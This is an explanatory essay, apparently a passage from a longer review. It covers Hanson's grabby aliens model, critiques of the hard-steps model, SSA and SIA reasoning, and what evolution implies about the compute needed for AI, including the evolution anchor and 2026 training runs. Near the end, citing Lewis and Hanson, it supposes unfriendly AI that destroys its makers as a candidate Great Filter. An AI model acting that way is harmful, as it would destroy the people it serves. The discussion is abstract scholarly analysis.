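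Slowly expanding civilisations would be easy to see, because the regions they controlled would usually look much larger than the full Moon. We have not noticed any, so Hanson and colleagues consider speeds below about a third of the speed of light very unlikely, and conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of it. Even half the speed of light fits our observations poorly, since at that speed, with n = 6, more than three-quarters of simulated civilisations can see another one when they begin. If the changes to alien-held space are subtle, however, we may have overlooked them, and the argument for high speed fails. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

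### What the model predicts

With these fits, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and if our descendants expand, they should meet another in roughly 0.2 to 2 Gyr. The share already held and the time until contact do not depend on the expansion speed. A higher n brings contact sooner because the civilisations start closer together in time. The middle half of the predicted waiting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 Gyr when n is 6, and from 0.19 to 0.88 Gyr when n is 12.

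The model also implies a smaller filter than the 22 orders of magnitude in the 1996 essay. Hanson and colleagues assume about 10⁸ stars in an average galaxy, which gives one expansion for every 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. Civilisations can be this much more common because light from most of them has not had time to reach us.

### Quiet civilisations

The model also limits how many quiet civilisations we should expect. Let R be the number of quiet civilisations for each grabby one. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, so each quiet civilisation has a 1/R chance of becoming grabby.

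Grabby civilisations are so rare that, with n = 6 and expansion near the speed of light, R must exceed about 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation in the whole past of our galaxy. To expect one active there now, R must exceed about 10 million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years.

Someone who gives humanity a one in ten chance of becoming grabby, and considers us typical, is assuming that R is 10. They should expect 10/10,000, or 0.001, other civilisations ever to have existed in our galaxy, and about 0.000001 to be active now. If grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light, they must be closer together to fit the same date, and the 0.001 rises to 0.008. Someone who believes that our galaxy has had a hundred other civilisations should put humanity's chance of becoming grabby at about one in a million.

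### Is our date typical?

Being early is surprising only if we should expect to be typical of some group. Treating our date as typical is a form of the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers of your kind who actually exist. Tristan Cook makes this point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which compares the results under several such rules. Cook reported that the results "fail to replicate" the finding that SSA implies grabby civilisations in our future. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, calling Cook's analysis detailed and careful but disputing the criticism.

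The choice of group matters as well. Hanson and colleagues count each civilisation once, at its start. If we counted individuals instead, it would be surprising to find ourselves outside a grabby civilisation, because one that holds a million galaxies might have far more inhabitants than all the quiet ones together.

According to a letter in the journal Inference, our evolution involved so many accidents that no life elsewhere will resemble us more closely than chimpanzees or even frogs do. Hanson excludes those animals from "advanced life", so on this view the term describes only humans. This objection is weaker against the grabby model, which requires only that something expands and visibly changes its surroundings, however little it resembles us.

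### The model without hard steps

The assumption of steady expansion at one common speed is also open to doubt. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) reviews studies in which settlement leaves large gaps, for example because settlers pass over less suitable worlds. Kipping suspects that self-copying machines would be less selective. The paper also uses a single expansion speed.

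According to the Hart-Tipler conjecture, no other technological civilisation has arisen in our galaxy, because if one had, its self-copying probes would have reached us by now. Kipping extends this reasoning to the whole universe without using hard steps. In this model, each galaxy has a constant chance λ per unit time of starting an expansion that leaves no room for observers like us. The share of the universe filled by today is then 1 − e^(−kλ), where k depends on how fast expansions spread and how early they can start.

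Expansions that began 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang and move at a tenth of the speed of light would now fill half of the universe if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. If expansions were ten times as common, they would fill 99.9% of the universe instead of half. The conclusion that very rare expansions can fill the universe therefore does not depend on hard steps.

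Kipping's model gives less reason to think that this has happened, because it takes today's date as given and so doesn't treat our early arrival as evidence. Kipping also points out that under SSA our existence in an empty region is consistent with almost any share, because observers like us would live only in such regions.

### Did Earth have any hard steps?

Kipping avoided hard steps partly because they had become controversial. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred, although critics had questioned parts of Carter's argument since the 1980s. Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright published the most thorough challenge in 2025, in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They offer an alternative in which Earth had no hard steps and humans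 evolved fairly soon after the environment allowed it, but they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly, because he saw no reason why it would have been delayed so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth was unfit for humans during most of its history. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 0.4 billion years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53–59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. Animals and cells with nuclei need much less, but they too had to wait for some oxygen.

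On this view, humans evolved quickly only by geological standards, and the timing does not show that the last step was easy. If the air became suitable 0.4 Gyr ago and complex life has about 1 Gyr left, the window for human evolution is 1.4 Gyr long. A single hard step that happened in that window would have a 29% chance of falling within the first 0.4 Gyr.

Mills and colleagues also question the common view that a step was probably hard if it happened only once. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without a trace. For example, biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis,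 until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

A step might also look unique because the first lineage to take it prevented others from following. It may have filled the niche, or destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it.

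Mills and colleagues apply the same reasoning to humans. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems, so most components of human intelligence exist in some form in other animals. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and our own species may have driven the others to extinction. These points make human uniqueness weaker evidence of a hard step, but they do not explain why, as far as anyone knows, only one narrow branch of animals ever came close to building a civilisation.

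Observations of other planets could help settle the question. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should show signs of life. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is the hard step, many should resemble the early Earth, with life but little oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on older planets.

### Hanson's reply

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepted that any one step might have waited for suitable conditions, but objected that this does not explain the overall pattern. The gaps between major changes in the history of life are similar to each other and to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but Hanson saw no reason why the pace of environmental change should match the time remaining.

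The even spacing is weaker evidence than this suggests. Mills and colleagues found that the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 Gyr, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr. Hard steps fall at random times, so four gaps with that average would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.65 Gyr. The candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than the hard-steps model usually predicts, although five events are too few to rule the model out. Hanson's point about the time remaining is stronger, because that match would be a coincidence under the delay account.

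Hanson also asked what would make visible civilisations so rare if there were no hard steps. Very unlikely try-once steps in the past could explain it, and Mills and colleagues agree that a planet's starting conditions might be one. But they also predict that, if their account is right, technology will be common on old enough planets. Hanson concluded that almost the entire filter would then have to lie between our stage and visible expansion, unless such expansion is impossible. Mills and colleagues do not address this problem, except to note that searches for alien signals have been very limited.

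### Two bottlenecks

Both Hanson and Mills's group treat the dates of the steps as important evidence. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the hardest steps may leave no trace in those dates. They single out the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps Carter suggested in 1983.

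Each of these transitions required a code and an interpreter that depend on each other. Genes, for example, specify the molecules that translate them, and those molecules help build the organism that copies the genes. Evolution has to find a code and an interpreter that fit together, although neither works without the other.

Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to suggest that such a transition is like a narrow mountain pass. Evolution may bring a population close to the pass, but small errors or cheating can push it down either side, into a stable way of life without the code. For language, people had to agree on what signals meant while learning to trust each other in risky group tasks such as hunting large animals, and failure at either would have undermined the other.

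Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish humans from other animals more sharply than Mills and colleagues do. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find food, but they cannot place one dance inside another or keep a record of a dance. Human language allows both nesting and lasting records, including stories that people pass on from memory. Prokopenko and colleagues accept that other species might be capable of language, but think those species are unlikely to evolve it.

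Passing a bottleneck of this kind could be extremely improbable and still happen early. A population that settles into another stable way of life may permanently lose its chance, so the few successes might happen soon after the transition becomes possible. The transition would then be more like a try-once step than a hard step, and would add little or nothing to n. Prokopenko and colleagues do not estimate how improbable either transition was.

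## What these arguments say about the difficulty of AI, 2010 to 2026

A step such as the origin of language could have been extremely improbable for evolution and still be easy for engineers to get past. Hanson has written little about this. In *The Great Filter*, intelligent machines appear only as possible crews for small, fast starships, and Hanson draws no conclusion from the hard steps about how difficult such machines would be to build. Most of the conclusions about AI come from other authors.

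### The evolutionary argument

Since the 1970s, some writers have argued that human evolution shows AI is within reach. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which evolved in birds, bats and insects long before people built aircraft. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

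Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In the first, the success of blind evolution shows that intelligence is not too hard to find, so engineers should be able to find it too, by any method. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. We cannot infer this from its success on Earth, because of the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom consider a scenario in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

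If intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, that would weaken the case that AI is feasible, but it wouldn't show that AI is hard. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution can only explore small changes that are immediately useful, while engineers can use theory and plan ahead. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is therefore at most an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it. If evolution needed a vast number of planets to produce intelligence, that bound is too high to be useful.

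### Two rules for reasoning about luck

Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on a philosophical dispute, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

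Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you are a random person among those God created, and heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

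The two rules disagree in the same way about planets. Under SSA, our existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution, but under SIA it favours easy evolution. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it does so by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh that.

SIA favours the view that evolution produces intelligence fairly reliably but takes billions of years, rather than the view that it does so as easily as possible. This is because SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, and if intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

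This route to AI is weak because it reaches a strong conclusion about biology while examining almost no biology. SIA also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we give that idea a prior probability above zero. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to go back to the evolutionary record. SSA does allow inferences from features that observers do not need. For example, if echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the 100% figure by a factor of 100.

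### Clever animals

The best evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from abilities that arose outside our own line of ancestors. Octopuses remember, use tools and communicate by sight, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Our existence did not require any of these animals to become clever, so their abilities are evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds without extraordinary luck.

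But all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved many times but always relied on light-sensitive proteins and control genes that were already present. The animals could also have benefited from the same lucky event in their environment. If large brains could evolve on land only after the dinosaurs died out, then the intelligence of crows and elephants depended on the same asteroid impact as ours, and octopuses, which evolved in the sea, would be better evidence.

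The brains of these animals may also work in ways that do not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any human and be useless for anything else. Shulman's slides leave three possibilities open: human intelligence evolves easily from a worm-like ancestor, there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or our common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain. The absence of a second human-like species does little to decide between them, since humans may have taken the niche before another species could.

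### Recent hard steps

The hard-steps model limits how many difficult changes could have happened recently. Suppose there were six hard steps and the last of them has just ended, 4.3 billion years (4.3 Gyr) after Earth became habitable. The other five then fall at random times within those 4.3 Gyr, so the chance that at least one fell within the last d billion years is

1 − (1 − d/4.3)⁵

This is about 11% for the last 100 million years and about 0.7% for the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom therefore concluded that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since that split. Catastrophes that make complex life fragile would raise these percentages, because they push the steps closer together.

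In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil went further and tentatively argued that apes became humans too quickly for the change to be a hard step. If it were one, Erdil reasoned, there should have been about a hundred hard steps, and Earth should have far less time left.

This depends on when the step first became possible. If only apes could have taken it, it became possible about 16 million years ago, by the dates in Shulman's slides, and the same formula gives about a 2% chance that a hard step would follow so soon. If many clever animals could have taken it, it may have been possible for 300 million years, and the chance rises to about 30%. A single very hard step, such as language, therefore remains possible. We also couldn't infer anything from the dates about a try-once step, because it has no typical waiting time.

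### The cost of rerunning evolution

The second version of the evolutionary argument requires an estimate of how much computing it would take to simulate evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total at any time, and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from 1 to about 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Running a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required operations per second by a billion.

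Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, but by their own inputs the low end should be about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. Computers were gaining one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would reach only about 10³¹. Engineers could need far less computation if they selected directly for intelligence, which evolution never did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

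Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. Over the history of nervous systems, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, known as the evolution anchor. This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where a year at 10³⁴ operations per second comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

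Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% among several estimates. Another estimate, the lifetime anchor, counts only the computing one human brain does by adulthood, and its median is about 10²⁸ operations.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the larger figure by estimating how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered. Assuming that living things compute no more efficiently than the human body or brain, they found upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had expected a simple artificial environment to work better than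 a copy of nature.

### What luck does to the estimate

Erdil pointed out that the anchor counts only the computing done on Earth, where evolution succeeded. If only one planet in N succeeds, engineers would have to run the whole search about N times to expect one success, so the estimate rises by a factor of N.

Only luck in the evolution of minds matters here, because engineers do not need to recreate the origin of life or the first complex cells. A cognitive step with a 1% chance of success, the average in Hanson's 1996 example, would add two orders of magnitude to the anchor. If the entire filter of 22 orders of magnitude lay in a single cognitive step, the anchor would rise to 10⁶³ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt's review lists the correction for luck as at most six orders of magnitude, but nothing in the evolutionary record sets a limit that low.

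When there are several hard steps, one long search does better than many short ones that each start from the beginning, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. According to a comment on Erdil's post, if one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, a single long search needs about 20/n extra orders of magnitude of computing. One hard step would add 20, two would add 10 however the difficulty is divided between them, and ten would add only two. Engineers could also save progress by copying the first success at each step into every other run, if they could recognise it.

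AI would therefore be hardest to produce if intelligence evolved through a small number of extremely hard steps, and the evidence from timing cannot rule this out.

### AI in 2026

Engineers have not needed anything like these amounts of computation. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from the success or failure of their own attempts. A commenter replied that "most" may leave out the largest models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶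 operations.

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution anchor with one cognitive step at 1% | 10⁴³ |
| Evolution anchor with the whole filter in one cognitive step | 10⁶³ |

The models in the table, which can write code and solve scientific problems, thus took at least 14 orders of magnitude less computing to train than the evolution anchor, and at least 20 times less than the lifetime anchor. One commenter on Erdil's post thought that the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, completely discredited the evolution anchor. Erdil replied that the anchor was only an upper bound. That bound is still consistent with what happened, but it no longer adds much, because the training runs are direct evidence of how much computing these abilities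 take.

The success of AI is weaker evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve because today's models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote. Evolution started without any examples of intelligent thought. If the hard step was the origin of language, the models did not have to repeat it, because they were trained on language that already existed.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how much the text matters. Patel and Han trained small models, pairing the training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models and methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a run of 10²⁶, and they tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions.

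Some abilities come from further training rather than from better prediction of text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, but that training started from models that had already learned from human writing. A system that developed general reasoning without any human data would be much better evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

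Current AI counts against one reason for thinking that intelligence is hard to produce. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, workable designs for intelligence are rare and no smooth path of improvement leads to them. Engineers have found designs that improve steadily with more computing power and better data, at least when there is human text to learn from. But evolution may have faced other obstacles, such as the large amount of energy that big brains use and the fact that language is of little use to the first animal able to speak it.

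### AI and the empty sky

A different argument starts from the fact that we see no sign of alien civilisations. In 2014 the philosopher Stuart Armstrong reasoned that a civilisation with advanced AI could easily colonise the universe, so whatever stops civilisations must usually stop them before they build it. He concluded that either most of the filter is behind us or AI is hard to build, because if AI were easy, humanity would be close to building it.

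Progress in AI makes the second option less likely, which should make us more confident that the filter is early. But the AI in this argument must be able to cross interstellar space and build copies of itself from raw materials, which takes much more than writing code. Armstrong's options also leave out the possibilities that interstellar travel is impossible or that AI systems would not try to expand. Disasters could also stop civilisations just before they build advanced AI, but they would have to stop almost all of them, including those that discovered technologies in a different order.

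The argument also assumes that we would see the expansions, but an expansion near the speed of light would reach us soon after its light did. If such expansions are as common as the grabby aliens model suggests, Armstrong's conclusion still holds, but the early filter has to account for only about 13 to 15 orders of magnitude instead of 22.

AI is also a popular candidate for the filter itself. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, argues that an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space could not be the filter, because its own expansion would be lasting and visible. Lewis credits the idea to Hanson, who ruled out an unfriendly super-AI as the disaster because it "should be visible". An AI that destroyed its makers and stayed at home could still be the filter.

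Lewis infers that the more of the filter you expect to lie ahead, the less you should worry about an expanding AI as the main danger. This doesn't make AI safe. In Lewis's example, one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life and one civilisation in ten survives the arrival of advanced AI. We would see no sign of other civilisations, and humanity would still have a 90% chance of destruction.

Fast expansion weakens Lewis's use of the silence as evidence. If hostile AIs travel at nearly the speed of light, observers they have not yet reached will usually see an empty sky however common the AIs are, so under SSA our empty sky is only weak evidence about how common they are. Lewis's other point does not depend on what we can see, because an AI that expands has passed the filter however fast it travels.

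According to Shulman and Bostrom, Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA should lower our confidence that AI powerful enough for interstellar travel is possible. SIA favours a large future filter, which would have to stop nearly all civilisations at our stage from expanding, but a sufficiently powerful AI should be able to overcome most obstacles to interstellar travel. The argument still applies if AI would expand too fast for anyone to see it coming, because the expansion would still remove the observers whom SIA counts.

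SIA therefore seems to favour human-level AI but count against AI that can cross the stars. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that another consequence of SIA may cancel Grace's conclusion. If computer simulations of people can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could run so many of them that most observers with our experiences would be simulated. SIA strongly favours that possibility, and advanced AI would make it easier to run so many simulations. The empty sky we see might then be part of a simulation.
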